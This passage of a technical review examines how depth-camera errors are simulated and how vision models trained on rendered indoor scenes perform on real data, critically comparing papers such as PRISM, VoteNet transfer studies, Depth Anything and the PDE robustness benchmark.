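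### Rendering the infrared pattern

A more realistic method simulates the camera's measurement and lets the errors arise from it. Planche and colleagues project the camera's dot pattern into a digital scene with a virtual spotlight, and photograph it with a virtual camera that has the real one's focal length and position. They add lens distortion, blur and random noise to the picture, then search for each block of it in the stored pattern. For a horizontal shift *u*, the mismatch of a block is

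*F*(*u*) = Σ | *I*ₛ(*x*, *y*) − *I*ₜ(*x* + *u*, *y*) |,

where *I*ₛ is the simulated picture, *I*ₜ is the pattern and the sum covers the pixels in the block. The shift with the smallest mismatch gives the disparity. A final step smooths the depth and fills some of the holes, as a real camera's software does.

Their simulated error closely matched the real Kinect's on surfaces tilted less than 70 degrees but was too large on steeper ones. Like real cameras, the block search also smooths away details smaller than the block, which exact depth preserves. Zhang and colleagues object that the fast rendering method behind such simulations cannot accurately reproduce the errors from shiny and transparent materials. The method is therefore unsuitable for simulating the glass table.

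Zhang and colleagues instead trace infrared rays as they reflect off surfaces and pass through them. Their renderer first produces a clean infrared image, and a noise model then makes it

noisy image = *γ* × clean image + *n*.

The random factor *γ* represents laser speckle, and *n* represents thermal noise in the camera. Photographing the same still scene many times with the real camera gives an estimate of the size of both. Semi-global matching, a widely used stereo algorithm, then looks for disparities that fit the two images without jumping too much between neighbouring pixels. The software discards any match that is barely better than the second-best one, and can also discard pixels where matching left to right and right to left gives different answers. Holes therefore tend to appear where the simulated dots are hard to match.

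Much of the result depends on the material settings. Zhang and colleagues aligned real objects on a table with a digital scene to within 2 millimetres and 1.5 degrees. They then adjusted the roughness, metallic quality, shininess and transparency of each digital object until its colour and infrared images matched the photographs. This requires both the physical object and a 3D model of it. The home robot's makers could do this for a few glass tables, but not for every object in 10,000 generated houses.

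Even this simulator simplifies infrared light. It sets every lamp's infrared output to 5% of its visible intensity, although filament bulbs emit a great deal of infrared and LED lamps emit very little. It also uses the red channel of the rendered image as the infrared image, but some black fabrics reflect almost no red light and still reflect infrared well.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated the RealSense D400 series in *RaSim* and found that the depth from their infrared images became much worse when the scene was 2 metres or more away. For distant scenes they therefore matched a pair of colour images, which were brighter and had more texture. This gives a model more varied training data, but the real device has only one colour camera and cannot do the same, so a tester who uses RaSim's distant scenes is not simulating the real device.

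The evidence for RaSim's realism is indirect. Liu and colleagues trained networks to repair the simulated depth, then used them as a starting point for a model that estimates the positions and orientations of household objects in real images. With RaSim's simulated depth, 85.5% of the estimates were accurate to within 10% of the object's diameter, compared with 84.6% for simple random noise and missing pixels, and 81.8% for a random starting point with no depth training. Simple noise therefore gave about three-quarters of the improvement. That may be enough for training, but it doesn't make simple noise adequate for a test that depends on the right pixels going missing.

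### Learning the errors from real cameras

Simulating the optics requires knowledge of the materials and of the camera's software. The alternative is to train a network on pairs of depth images, one clean and one from a real camera, until it can predict the errors. PRISM divides these errors into two kinds:

simulated depth = (1 − *M*) × (exact depth + *R*).

*M* is 1 where the camera gives no reading and 0 elsewhere, so it sets the measured depth to zero in every hole. *R* is the error in the readings the camera does give.

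One network predicts *M* from the colour image, the exact depth and features from MoGe2, a large network that estimates 3D geometry from photographs. Liang and colleagues include these features because they expect them to carry information about materials such as glass and metal. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, then produces *R*.

Holes often cover less than 10% of the image, so a network can look accurate while predicting very few of them. In training, Liang and colleagues weighted missed holes three times as heavily and used every hole pixel but only the most difficult of the other pixels. These and other training changes raised the share of real hole pixels that the network found from 48.5% to 99.1%.

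They ran the older simulators on the same data and compared the results with real depth from a RealSense D435. Stable-Sim2Real (Xu et al., 2025) is another learned method based on diffusion models. The hole overlap in the table is the number of pixels that are holes in both images, divided by the number that are holes in either. The last column gives the success rate of real robot arms on six handling tasks after training on each kind of depth.

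| Source of depth errors | Mean error where the camera gave a reading | Hole overlap | Robot success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact depth) | Not reported | Not reported | 38.9% |
| Random noise and holes | 17.8 cm | Not reported | 53.4% |
| DepthSynth | 9.4 cm | 65.1% | 64.9% |
| Ray-traced active stereo | 7.8 cm | 80.6% | 78.2% |
| Stable-Sim2Real | 7.0 cm | 87.6% | 89.1% |
| PRISM | 5.2 cm | 95.2% | 92.1% |

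PRISM's error is about a quarter lower than Stable-Sim2Real's and 45% lower than DepthSynth's. Liang and colleagues do not report the error of exact depth in this comparison, so readers cannot tell how much of the original gap PRISM removes.

The test was also easier than it looks. The training, validation and test sets are each listed with 39 scenes, the same number as the whole dataset, so the test images apparently come from scenes the networks had already seen. In a more convincing second test, on Kinect images from a different dataset, PRISM's hole overlap was still 92.3%, against 75.6% for Stable-Sim2Real. However, both cameras project infrared patterns, and Liang and colleagues say PRISM does not transfer reliably to time-of-flight cameras or lidar.

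A simulator with a smaller error per pixel is not always more realistic. Suppose real depth readings scatter around their average in a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. A simulator that reproduces this scatter exactly will differ from a real reading by 1.13*σ* on average, because the two errors are independent. One that always returns the average will differ by only 0.80*σ*. A simulator whose depth is too smooth can therefore have a lower error per pixel than a realistic one.

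The robot results avoid that problem, though they measure how useful the depth is for training, not how accurate it is for testing. In one task, which resembles the glass table, a robot had to open a microwave with a partly transparent door and put a slice of bread inside. Liang and colleagues report that robots with standard training often treated the door as empty space and crashed into it. In one set of trials, training with random noise and holes gave an average of 3.7 successes out of 20, ray-traced active stereo gave 10.3, Stable-Sim2Real gave 16.3 and PRISM gave 16.7. PRISM's more accurate holes therefore gave it little advantage over Stable-Sim2Real on this task.

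### Masked Depth Modeling

Tan and colleagues use simulated camera errors to train LingBot-Depth, a network that takes a colour image and an incomplete depth image and fills in the missing depth. The training method, Masked Depth Modeling, hides part of the depth image, and the network learns to restore it.

Earlier methods usually hid random patches of the depth image, which are often easy to fill in because the surrounding readings come from the same surface. A real camera may record no depth for an entire glass door, leaving the network with only the colour image. Tan and colleagues therefore start with the camera's own holes. They divide the depth image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, hide every patch that has no readings, and hide each partly empty patch with a probability of 75%. If this hides too few patches, they hide others at random until 60 to 90% are hidden. The network always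 receives the complete colour image. Training penalises the difference between its output and a reference depth image wherever the reference has a value.

This requires depth images with realistic holes, paired with the correct depth. Tan and colleagues rendered 442 indoor scenes in Blender, and for each view produced a colour image, exact depth and a pair of infrared-style images with a speckle pattern. They then applied semi-global matching to the pair to produce faulty depth. They varied the baseline at random from 5 to 20 centimetres and the focal length from 16 to 28 millimetres, so the data represents a range of possible cameras. At a given distance and focal length, the same disparity error causes four times as much depth error with the shortest baseline as with the longest. Anyone testing a particular robot would have to set both values to match its camera.

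The paper gives the number of rendered samples as 10 million in one place and 1 million in others. The smaller number is more plausible, because 10 million is also the paper's total for all the training data, including seven public datasets and about 2 million real captures. For the real captures, a stereo network supplied the reference depth, and Tan and colleagues removed pixels where its left and right results disagreed. The reference depth is therefore an estimate, and it may well be missing where glass makes matching hardest.

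The simulated depth had more holes than the real captures, which Tan and colleagues link to the open-source matching algorithm they used. A test with this data could therefore make a camera look worse than it is. They do not report how much the simulated depth differed from real sensor depth, or how well LingBot-Depth works without the rendered data, so the simulation's contribution is unknown.

LingBot-Depth repaired damaged depth data well in its developers' tests. They removed blocks of depth from the real indoor images in NYUv2 and added noise. At the most severe setting, the model's root-mean-square error was 0.181 metres, compared with 0.309 for the best competing method. But this damage was artificial, and the holes did not depend on the material. The grasping experiment used a real camera's errors. A robot hand picked up a steel cup, a transparent cup and a toy car in 49 of 60 attempts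 with repaired depth, and 34 of 60 with raw depth. It could not grasp a transparent storage box at all with raw depth, but succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts with repaired depth.

If the home robot's makers add a network that fills in missing depth, they also have to test its guesses. Missing depth at the glass table might have made the robot slow down, but the robot can't tell a wrong guess from any other reading. Tests of the network can't use exact depth as input, because it would have nothing to repair.

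### What the simulators leave out

Some errors depend on details that the digital scene lacks. Zhang and colleagues fit one set of material values to each part of an object, so a whole tabletop is uniformly clean or dusty, although a dusty patch scatters more light back to the camera. PRISM can misclassify a mirror as a window and predict the wrong holes in the depth map, and it handles wires thinner than 2 millimetres poorly. It also leaves out camera vibration and interference between several cameras.

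Simulated and real errors can also differ in timing. PRISM processes every frame separately, so its holes can flicker on surfaces where a real camera's holes might persist. Suppose the camera misses the glass table in half of all frames. If misses are independent between frames, the robot has a 99.9% chance of detecting the table at least once in ten frames. If the table is missing from all ten frames on half of the approaches, the chance is 50%. Both cases have the same share of missing readings, but the collision rate could be very different.

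The camera's software is perhaps the hardest part to copy, because manufacturers often keep their filters secret. Filters may smooth the depth, fill holes or reject doubtful readings, and each choice changes what the robot receives at the edge of the table. Planche and colleagues suggest passing real images of the projected pattern through the simulator's matching software and comparing the result with the depth the camera reports. The difference is an estimate of the hidden filters' effect. This estimate applies only to the software version tested, so an update that changed the filters would require a new comparison.

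## What is lost when a model trained on rendered rooms meets a real camera

Errors in simulated depth matter only if they change what a model does with real images. The direct test is to train one model on rendered rooms and another on real recordings, then compare their scores on real recordings that neither has seen. For the home robot, the difference between the two scores is the accuracy lost by training in rendered living rooms.

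Researchers have tested models trained on rendered images on real ones for about ten years. Object detectors lose most of their score, but models that estimate depth from a single photograph do very well on real images, even though they too learn largely from rendered ones.

### Rendered rooms first, real rooms second

In *Understanding Real World Indoor Scenes With Synthetic Data*, Handa, Pătrăucean and colleagues (2016) trained a network to label the object at every pixel from depth alone. They rendered 10,030 depth images of digital rooms, added noise from a published model of the Kinect, and filled the holes in the images with software supplied with NYUv2, a collection of real depth-camera images. For each pixel, the network received the depth, the height above the floor and the angle between the surface and the direction of gravity.

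A network trained only on rendered depth reached a class accuracy of 42.6% on real NYUv2 images with 11 classes of object and surface. Class accuracy is the share of a class's pixels that the network labels correctly, averaged over the classes. Training on NYUv2's 795 real training images instead gave 53.7%, and training on rendered depth before continuing on those real images (fine-tuning) gave 59.1%.

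The rendered-only network's 11-point deficit was spread very unevenly across object classes. It labelled more chair pixels correctly than the network trained on real images (68.5% against 51.0%) and did about as well on tables. But it labelled only 0.3% of window pixels correctly, against 24.5%, and no television pixels. Handa and colleagues attributed these failures to how few windows and televisions their digital rooms contained, which a better noise model would not have fixed. The chair result slightly overstates the network's performance, because class accuracy doesn't count the pixels it wrongly labels as chair.

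The noise model's own contribution is unknown because Handa and colleagues never trained on rendered depth without it. Every network also started from weights pretrained on real colour photographs, so even the "rendered only" network had learned edges and shapes from real camera images.

Rendered images helped less when more real ones were available. With 13 classes and dropout, a standard guard against memorising the training data, training first on rendered depth added 3.9 points on NYUv2 but only 0.9 points on SUN RGB-D, which has more than 5,000 real training images.

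McCormac and colleagues tested whether pretraining a network on the 5 million rendered images of SceneNet RGB-D worked better than pretraining one on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs labelled with what they show. They fine-tuned both networks on real rooms and scored them by mean intersection over union (IoU). For each class, IoU is the number of pixels assigned to that class in both the prediction and the correct labels, divided by the number assigned to it in either. The score is the average over all classes, so labelling everything a chair lowers it.

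Using colour alone, the network pretrained on rendered rooms scored 41.8 on NYUv2, against 33.7 for the one pretrained on ImageNet. On SUN RGB-D, the scores were 43.8 and 40.3. The comparison slightly favoured the rendered rooms, because they were used to pretrain the whole network, while ImageNet supplied weights for only the first half and the rest started at random. McCormac and colleagues also decided when to stop training by checking the same images they used for the reported scores, which probably made all the scores slightly too high.

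Adding depth raised the rendered network's mean IoU to 48.2 on NYUv2 and 49.8 on SUN RGB-D. On SUN RGB-D, accuracy for tables rose from 60.1% to 72.8%, but accuracy for windows fell from 69.0% to 61.7%. Poor depth readings on glass in real images could explain the fall, but so could the network's design, since the version with depth had fewer channels for colour. Window accuracy also rose slightly on NYUv2.

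Roberts and colleagues ran a similar test with Hypersim, which has far fewer but more realistic images. Pre-training on Hypersim raised mean IoU on NYUv2 from 45.2 to 51.6 with 13 classes. With Hypersim and a quarter of the real training images, about 200, the network reached 46.4, so the renderings more than made up for the loss of some 600 hand-labelled photographs. With 40 finer classes, the pre-trained network needed half of the real images to outperform one trained on all of them without Hypersim.

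These results support using rendered rooms in training, but they are a poor guide to the domain gap. Nearly every network had been trained on real images from the same collection as the test images, whereas a model used in a customer's living room will not have been trained on images of that room.

### Moving a detector from one collection to another

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Domain Gaps for Indoor 3D Object Detection*, measured the gap without that practice. They trained VoteNet, a widely used point-cloud detector, on one collection of indoor scenes and tested it on another. VoteNet takes a sample of points and uses each to predict the centre of the surrounding object. It proposes a box and a class name where many predictions cluster. Each training scene supplied 40,000 points with their heights and colours.

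Two of the five collections, ScanNet and SUN RGB-D, are real. ScanNet's point clouds come from videos that cover each room thoroughly. Each SUN RGB-D point cloud comes from a single depth image, so everything hidden from that viewpoint is missing. The other three collections are synthetic. Designers laid out the rooms in 3D-FRONT. Zhao and colleagues generated the 10,000 single rooms in ProcTHOR-OD with ProcTHOR's rules, then made ProcFront by keeping those layouts and replacing the objects with 3D-FRONT models of similar size. The synthetic points lie exactly on the digital surfaces, with none of the gaps that a scan leaves.

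In the table, the first mAP is for a detector trained on the collection in the first column. The second is for a detector trained on other scenes in the collection used for testing.

| Trained on | Tested on | Object classes | mAP | mAP if trained on the test collection | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcTHOR-OD (synthetic) | ScanNet (real) | 8 | 18.9 | 46.3 | 41% |
| 3D-FRONT (synthetic) | ScanNet (real) | 10 | 12.6 | 48.1 | 26% |
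| 3D-FRONT (synthetic) | SUN RGB-D (real) | 10 | 9.9 | 45.5 | 22% |
| ScanNet (real) | SUN RGB-D (real) | 14 | 23.6 | 45.7 | 52% |
| ProcFront (synthetic) | 3D-FRONT (synthetic), different layouts | 9 | 30.4 | 79.5 | 38% |
| ProcTHOR-OD (synthetic) | ProcFront (synthetic), different objects | 9 | 25.9 | 54.7 | 47% |

For the two fully synthetic pairs, the scores in the paper's text differ from those in its tables, and the error remains in the paper's second version. The text gives a fall from 93.81 to 22.62 when the layout changes and from 73.28 to 25.64 when the objects change. The tables are more likely to be right, because their per-class scores average to the totals shown here.

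Zhao and colleagues count a detection as correct if the name is right and the predicted box overlaps the true box with an IoU of at least 0.25, here measured by volume. If a predicted box has the right size but is shifted along its length by a fraction *s*, then

IoU = (1 − *s*) / (1 + *s*),

which is 0.25 at *s* = 0.6. A detector could place a one-metre table 60 centimetres too far away and still get full marks, while the robot drove into it. On the other hand, calling a desk a table is harmless for a robot that only has to stop, but it costs the detector marks.

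The losses also vary widely between objects. On ScanNet, the detector trained on ProcTHOR-OD scored 30.1 for tables, against 45.6 for the one trained on ScanNet, and it kept a similar share of the score for chairs and sofas. For beds it scored 23.3 against 77.7, for desks 6.9 against 55.8, and for cabinets 0.5 against 22.4. A single average would hide which furniture the robot is likely to miss.

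### How much of the loss comes from rendering

The three synthetic-to-real losses must come partly from the change of dataset, not only from rendering. The detector trained on ScanNet, whose data comes entirely from real rooms and real depth cameras, still got only about half of the available score on SUN RGB-D.

The scores for individual classes are more useful than the averages in the table for measuring the effect of rendering, because the averages cover different object classes. Subtracting a loss over 14 classes from a loss over 10 would mix the effect of rendering with the effect of including toilets and sinks. Averaged over the ten classes that appear in both SUN RGB-D experiments, the detector trained on 3D-FRONT scores 9.9 and the one trained on ScanNet scores 23.3. The detectors trained on SUN RGB-D itself score 44 to 46 on the same classes.

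By this rough calculation, training on another real collection instead of SUN RGB-D lowers the score by about 21 points, and training on a synthetic one lowers it by another 13. About three-fifths of the loss would therefore have happened with real training data. The 13-point figure may be too low, because the ScanNet detector had only 1,201 training scenes while the 3D-FRONT detector had 5,080, and the real data might have done better still with equal numbers. That figure also includes the effect of 3D-FRONT's tidier rooms and different furniture, which come from the designers' choices and would remain even with a perfect renderer.

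Moving from ScanNet to SUN RGB-D changes more than the quality of the point clouds, although Zhao and colleagues say it isolates that factor because both collections are real. The two collections also show different rooms and furniture, and a detector may have trouble with an unfamiliar sofa even when the scan captures all of it. A cleaner test would compare single depth images from the ScanNet videos with full scans of the same rooms.

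The fully synthetic pairs come closer to isolating a cause. ProcTHOR-OD and ProcFront have the same layouts, so the fall from 54.7 to 25.9 comes mainly from the change of furniture models. Between ProcFront and 3D-FRONT, which share furniture models, the score falls from 79.5 to 30.4. The separation is still imperfect because Zhao and colleagues resized and rotated each 3D-FRONT model to fit the box of the object it replaced, so the furniture in the two datasets is not quite identical. Some class scores are also strange. For TV stands in 3D-FRONT, the detector trained on ProcFront scored 21.1, and the one trained on 3D-FRONT scored 0.6.

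Still, the score fell by more than half in both pairs, even though neither involved a camera. So before paying for real trials, the home robot's makers can test their detector, at almost no cost, in rooms from a generator that wasn't used to train it. If it fails there, it will probably fail in real homes too. Passing is much weaker evidence that it will work in real homes, because the new rooms will still have exact depth at the glass table.

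A detector trained on ProcTHOR-OD scores 18.9 on ScanNet, against 12.6 for one trained on 3D-FRONT. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to ProcTHOR-OD's larger size, but part of it arises because the two experiments use different sets of classes. On the eight classes they share, the detector trained on 3D-FRONT scores 14.0, which narrows the gap from 6.3 points to 4.9. The datasets also differ in their layouts and objects, so size is only one possible reason for the remaining gap.

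### What reduces the loss

The remedy that requires the least information about the new collection uses only the average size of each kind of object in it, which VoteNet needs as a starting point for its bounding boxes. Zhao and colleagues also tried simulating scan defects during training. Their program shifts each point at random and removes points that would be hidden from a set of virtual cameras. The result resembles a noisy, incomplete scan, but the holes depend on viewpoint rather than material, so a glass tabletop in plain view stays in the point cloud.

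Self-training uses unlabelled real scans. A detector trained on the synthetic rooms, called the teacher, labels objects in the real scans. A second detector, the student, learns from those labels, and the teacher's weights then move slowly towards the student's. Because the student may learn the teacher's mistakes, one version compares each detected object with the most similar objects from the synthetic rooms and keeps the label only if enough of them belong to the same class.

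Finally, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the detectors on 10 or 100 labelled scenes from the new collection. The table shows the resulting mAP.

| Remedy | ProcTHOR-OD to ScanNet | 3D-FRONT to ScanNet | 3D-FRONT to SUN RGB-D | ScanNet to SUN RGB-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 12.6 | 9.9 | 23.6 |
| Average object sizes | 18.9 | 13.5 | 9.9 | 25.6 |
| Simulated scan defects | 20.3 | 16.7 | 10.6 | 25.3 |
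| Self-training | 20.4 | 15.0 | 10.3 | 25.3 |
| Self-training with label check | 20.9 | 15.3 | 10.4 | 24.9 |
| 10 labelled scenes | 17.5 | 14.1 | 10.4 | 24.1 |
| 100 labelled scenes | 33.9 | 25.8 | 10.5 | 24.6 |
| Full training set of the test collection | 46.3 | 48.1 | 45.5 | 45.7 |

No method that avoids real labels helped much. On the transfer from ProcTHOR-OD to ScanNet, the best one recovered 2 of the 27 missing points. Zhao and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance. The paper's table also doesn't fully support two of its claims. Ten labelled scenes did not always help, since they lowered the score on the transfer from ProcTHOR-OD to ScanNet, and the label check made self-training slightly worse on the transfer from ScanNet to SUN RGB-D.

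Adding simulated scan defects to the training data improved all four results on real data, with the largest gain when the detector was trained on 3D-FRONT and tested on ScanNet. It lowered the score in both fully synthetic pairs, from 30.4 to 28.2 when the layout changed and from 25.9 to 24.3 when the objects changed. The test scenes in those pairs had no scan defects, so the detector had been trained to handle a problem that was absent.

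A hundred labelled ScanNet rooms raised the score of the detector trained on ProcTHOR-OD from 18.9 to 33.9, recovering more than half of the loss, but a hundred labelled SUN RGB-D scenes recovered almost nothing. One likely reason is that SUN RGB-D scenes are much smaller. A ScanNet scene is a whole scanned room with about 19 labelled objects on average, while a SUN RGB-D scene is a single view with 5 or 6. The hundred SUN RGB-D scenes therefore contained less than a third as many labelled objects, and many of those were incomplete.

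For the home robot, labelling 100 living rooms would be expensive but possible. It would help to scan each room fully before labelling it. The makers would also have to keep those rooms out of the final test, or the robot would again be tested on rooms it had trained on.

### Depth from a single photograph

A monocular depth estimation model has to infer distances from a single colour image, using perspective, shading, familiar sizes and whatever other patterns it learned in training. It faces a different gap between rendered and real images because it doesn't use depth-sensor readings, which can go missing at a glass table.

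The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) describes early depth models as poor at handling images unlike their training data. Recent ones generalise much better, which the survey attributes to large models and training sets of up to tens of millions of images. Some of those images are synthetic, and many have no depth labels.

*Depth Anything V2* (2024) introduced a training method that uses rendered images only to train a teacher model. The teacher learns from 595,000 synthetic images with exact depth, then estimates depth for 62 million real photographs. Smaller student models train only on those photographs and estimates, so they learn how the real world looks while the knowledge of exact depth reaches them through the teacher.

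Rendered depth is exact, which makes it a poor substitute for sensor output but a good source of training labels. Some developers prefer it because real depth labels are often wrong. *Depth Anything V2* shows an example with incorrect depth labels for a mirror and thin structures. *Depth Anything 3* (2025) describes real depth datasets in general as poor and, like V2, trains its teacher only on synthetic data, which it also credits with finer geometric detail. Its synthetic collections include 344 scenes from Hypersim.

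Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, built Vision Banana by continuing to train Nano Banana Pro, a text-to-image model, with a small proportion of vision tasks in the mix. The model answers these tasks by producing a picture. For depth, the picture is a coloured map that a program can convert back to metres. All of the depth examples came from rendering engines, and none of the training data came from the datasets used for testing.

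The metric δ1 is the fraction of pixels whose estimated depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. Averaged over four real datasets, Vision Banana scored 0.929 and Depth Anything 3 scored 0.918. One of the four, KITTI, consists of road scenes, so the average is not purely indoor. The lead of 0.011 is too small to mean much for a robot, but both scores are high for models whose exact depth labels came from renderings.

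The score is less reassuring for nearby objects. For a table 1.5 metres away, any estimate from 1.2 to about 1.9 metres counts as correct. As with AbsRel, a good average can also hide errors on the table, since the 7% of pixels outside the limits could cover all of it.

### Metres, scale and faulty answer keys

Many depth scores rescale the model's estimates before calculating the error. *Emergent Extreme-View Geometry in 3D Foundation Models* (2025), for example, multiplies each estimated depth image by the median true depth divided by the median estimate. If a model places everything at exactly half its real distance, this correction doubles every estimate and the model gets a perfect score. A robot using that model has no true median to correct with, so it would place a glass table at half its real distance and stop much too early. A model that doubled every distance would also get a perfect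 score, but a robot using it would hit the table.

The basic models in *Depth Anything V2* need even more help, because they estimate inverse depth only up to an unknown scale and shift. If *q* is the model's output for a pixel at depth *z*, then

1/*z* = *a q* + *b*,

where *a* and *b* are unknown and may differ for each image. A table at 1.5 metres in front of a wall at 3 metres has inverse depths of 0.67 and 0.33. A table at 0.75 metres in front of a wall at 1.5 metres has inverse depths of 1.33 and 0.67. Doubling *a* and *b* turns one pair into the other, so the same output fits both rooms. The project offers separate versions fine-tuned to estimate metres. Anyone choosing a model for a robot needs the score of the metric version, without any correction from the true depth.

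The depth readings in real test data can also be wrong. If the depth camera recorded the distance to a reflection instead of to the mirror itself, a model that estimates the mirror's distance correctly is marked wrong at those pixels, and one that repeats the camera's mistake is marked right. Real test images can therefore make a good model look worse where a robot most needs accurate depth. Before using glass tables to judge a depth model, the makers of the home robot would have to measure them another way, such as with a tape measure or by coating them with matte spray before scanning.

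### Why depth models transfer better than detectors

The figures for depth models and for VoteNet are not directly comparable. VoteNet lost 59% of its performance between ProcTHOR-OD and ScanNet, but a δ1 of 0.93 does not mean that a depth model lost 7%. Measuring that loss would require training the same depth model on real depth data as plentiful and accurate as the synthetic data, and nobody has such data. Even so, the depth models clearly work on real photographs, while VoteNet often failed to find furniture when it was tested on a different collection from the one it was trained on. Several differences between the two cases probably contribute to this gap.

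One difference is prior experience with real images. The teacher in *Depth Anything V2* builds on DINOv2, a network already trained on a huge number of photographs. Nano Banana Pro had learned to generate realistic pictures before Gabeur and colleagues trained it to output depth. They conclude that the image generator already had the internal representations it needed, and that the rendered examples mainly taught it how to express them. VoteNet had no comparable pretraining, so it had to learn what furniture looks like, how rooms are arranged and how a point cloud is distributed from only 1,000 to 8,000 scenes.

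Prior training makes it harder to tell how different the test images were from the model's training data. Gabeur and colleagues kept the test collections out of the new training data, but the original image generator may already have been trained on those images or similar ones. A photograph of a living room may differ from anything in a set of renderings but closely resemble pictures in a training set that includes a large part of the internet's photographs.

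Training also uses real photographs. *Depth Anything V2* trains its student models on 62 million of them, roughly a hundred times the number of rendered images. *EfficientDepth* (2025), which presents a fast depth model, describes synthetic data as crucial for fine detail but warns that synthetic data alone may generalise poorly to real images. Its developers adapt the model mostly with real photographs that another model has labelled. Vision Banana is a partial exception, because its new depth examples were all rendered, but Gabeur and colleagues kept mixing in the generator's original image data.

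This resembles the self-training that improved VoteNet by only a point or two. The difference may lie in the teacher's quality. VoteNet's teacher started with an mAP of 10 to 19 on real rooms, so its labels were mostly missing or wrong. A depth teacher that is accurate on most photographs gives its students a much better start, but they can still learn its consistent mistakes. If the teacher always gives a glass tabletop the depth of whatever is behind it, students trained on its labels for 62 million photographs will learn to do the same.

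Depth estimation is also a more stable task across datasets than object detection. A metre is the same length in every dataset, but whether an object counts as a "desk", "table" or "cabinet" depends on who wrote the labels. A depth model does not need to name objects, and it can still use perspective and shading when a sofa looks unfamiliar. VoteNet must name each object and estimate its full extent, including parts that the scan missed. It also takes a measured point cloud as input, so that input contains the sensor's defects.

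The papers do not separate these explanations. That would require training the same architecture on both tasks, with and without earlier training on photographs, and with and without real images in the second stage. Until then, the makers of the home robot should not infer from the success of rendered training for a depth model that a rendered test works for their detector.

### Restyled renderings and a hidden real test

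Changing only the appearance of a rendered scene would isolate one cause that Zhao and colleagues could not. *Physical AI Smart Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the material for such a test. Its benchmark has 282.5 hours of video from 1,799 fixed cameras, nearly all of them virtual, in indoor places such as warehouses, hospitals and shops. A system must find people, forklifts and several kinds of robot, put a 3D box around each, and keep track of which is which across cameras.

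The 2026 edition adds restyled renderings. Cosmos Transfer 2.5, an NVIDIA image and video model, takes the rendered colour video, an edge map computed from the exact depth, and a written description of the desired look. It repaints the video with different lighting, materials and textures. The objects and cameras should stay where they were, so the original labels still apply. If a tracker does worse on the repainted video, Wang and colleagues can attribute the drop to appearance.

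That attribution depends on how faithfully the model repaints. If it moves the edge of a pallet or removes a distant person, the old label becomes wrong and the resulting error is wrongly attributed to the tracker. Wang and colleagues also note that the model works on one view at a time. It might therefore paint the same forklift slightly differently in two camera views, which would add a tracking difficulty that real warehouses don't have.

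Restyling does nothing for depth cameras, because it changes the colour images and leaves the depth images exact. A glass table could gain realistic reflections and still have perfect depth. The edge map might even help the repainting model make the tabletop more visible than it would be in a photograph. Restyling and sensor simulation solve different problems, so the makers of an RGB-D robot need both.

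The benchmark also has a hidden test set from two real warehouses, with four cameras in one and seven in the other. On this set, systems must work from colour alone. A reconstruction network estimated the camera positions, and people labelled the 3D boxes by checking them in several views at once. Participants submit their results to a server and may not label the test images themselves, which makes it hard to tune a system to the answers.

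The score is a 3D version of Higher Order Tracking Accuracy (HOTA). At a given matching threshold α,

HOTA_α = √(DetA_α × AssA_α),

where DetA measures how well the system finds objects and AssA how well it keeps their identities. A system that finds objects well (0.8) but often confuses them (0.5) gets 0.63, or 63 on the 100-point scale of the leaderboards. For a safety test, the two parts are better reported separately. A robot that confuses two people may still avoid both, but it cannot avoid somebody it has not detected.

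Wang and colleagues report leaderboards only for the earlier, fully synthetic editions. In 2025, the best system used colour and exact depth and scored 69.9, and the best colour-only system scored 67.3. The paper gives no score on the real warehouses, so the benchmark does not yet measure the gap between synthetic and real data.

Suppose that, when those scores appear, a tracker gets 70 on rendered video, 62 on restyled video and 40 in the real warehouses. The 8-point drop would be due to appearance if the restyling is faithful. The further 22-point drop could come from differences in appearance that the restyling missed, from different layouts and objects, or from errors in the estimated camera positions. Two warehouses are also a small sample, and their fixed cameras look down on the scene, while the home robot's camera moves around near the floor.

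## Stress tests that change one thing in a rendered room

A low score in Wang and colleagues' real warehouses could have several causes, but in a rendered room a tester can change one thing and keep everything else the same. The tester renders a base scene, such as a living room with a lamp and a chair, and records the vision model's output. A program then moves only the lamp, or replaces only the chair's fabric, and renders the room again. Any difference between the two outputs comes from that change.

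Comparing each room with itself also takes far fewer images than comparing different rooms. Suppose a model's error varies between rooms with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and dimming adds an average of 4 points, with a standard deviation of 2. Comparing 25 bright rooms with 25 other rooms that are dim gives a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the effect could easily go undetected. Using the same 25 rooms in both lights reduces the standard error to 0.4 points.

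### The PDE benchmark

*Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (Nugent, Wu et al., 2025) applies this method to nine models that estimate depth from a single colour image. Earlier robustness tests for such models applied filters to finished images, so they could not test changes such as a moved lamp or a turned chair. The paper's benchmark, PDE (Procedural Depth Evaluation), has 38 scenes and 13,693 variations of them, covering about a dozen kinds of change to the light, the materials, the camera and the main object. Some scenes are outdoors or underwater, so the average results do not reflect indoor scenes alone.

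PDE scores each model in three ways. If *e*ᵢ is the error of the model's depth estimate for variation *i*, and a scene has *n* variations, then

average error *ē* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *e*ᵢ.

Accuracy instability measures how widely the errors scatter around that average. Written as a standard deviation, it is

*s* = √[ (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*e*ᵢ − *ē*)² ].

A model with errors of 2, 2, 2 and 2% has the same average error as one with errors of 0, 0, 0 and 8%, but the first has an instability of zero and the second has an instability of 3.5. For a safety test, the 8% error may matter more than the average.

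Self-inconsistency leaves out the true depth and compares the model with itself:

*c* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *E*(*d̂*ᵢ, *d̂*₀),

where *d̂*ᵢ is the estimate for variation *i*, *d̂*₀ is the estimate for the base scene and *E* is the same error measure as before. It catches something that instability misses. If a model bends a flat tabletop up by 2% in one light and down by 2% in another, its error is the same both times, but the two estimates differ by about 4%. A low value is no guarantee of safety, though. A model that always gives a glass tabletop the depth of the carpet behind it is perfectly self-consistent.

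The scores cover only the pixels of the main object. Before scoring, Nugent and colleagues rescale and shift each depth estimate to fit the object's true depth as closely as possible. For models that output inverse depth, they apply the same correction to inverse depth. A model can therefore score well despite a large error in distance, as with other depth scores that use such a correction, so PDE's main results concern only the object's shape. In a second set of results, which allows rescaling but no shift, the root-mean-square error for the five models in both sets rises from about 12 to 37 centimetres.

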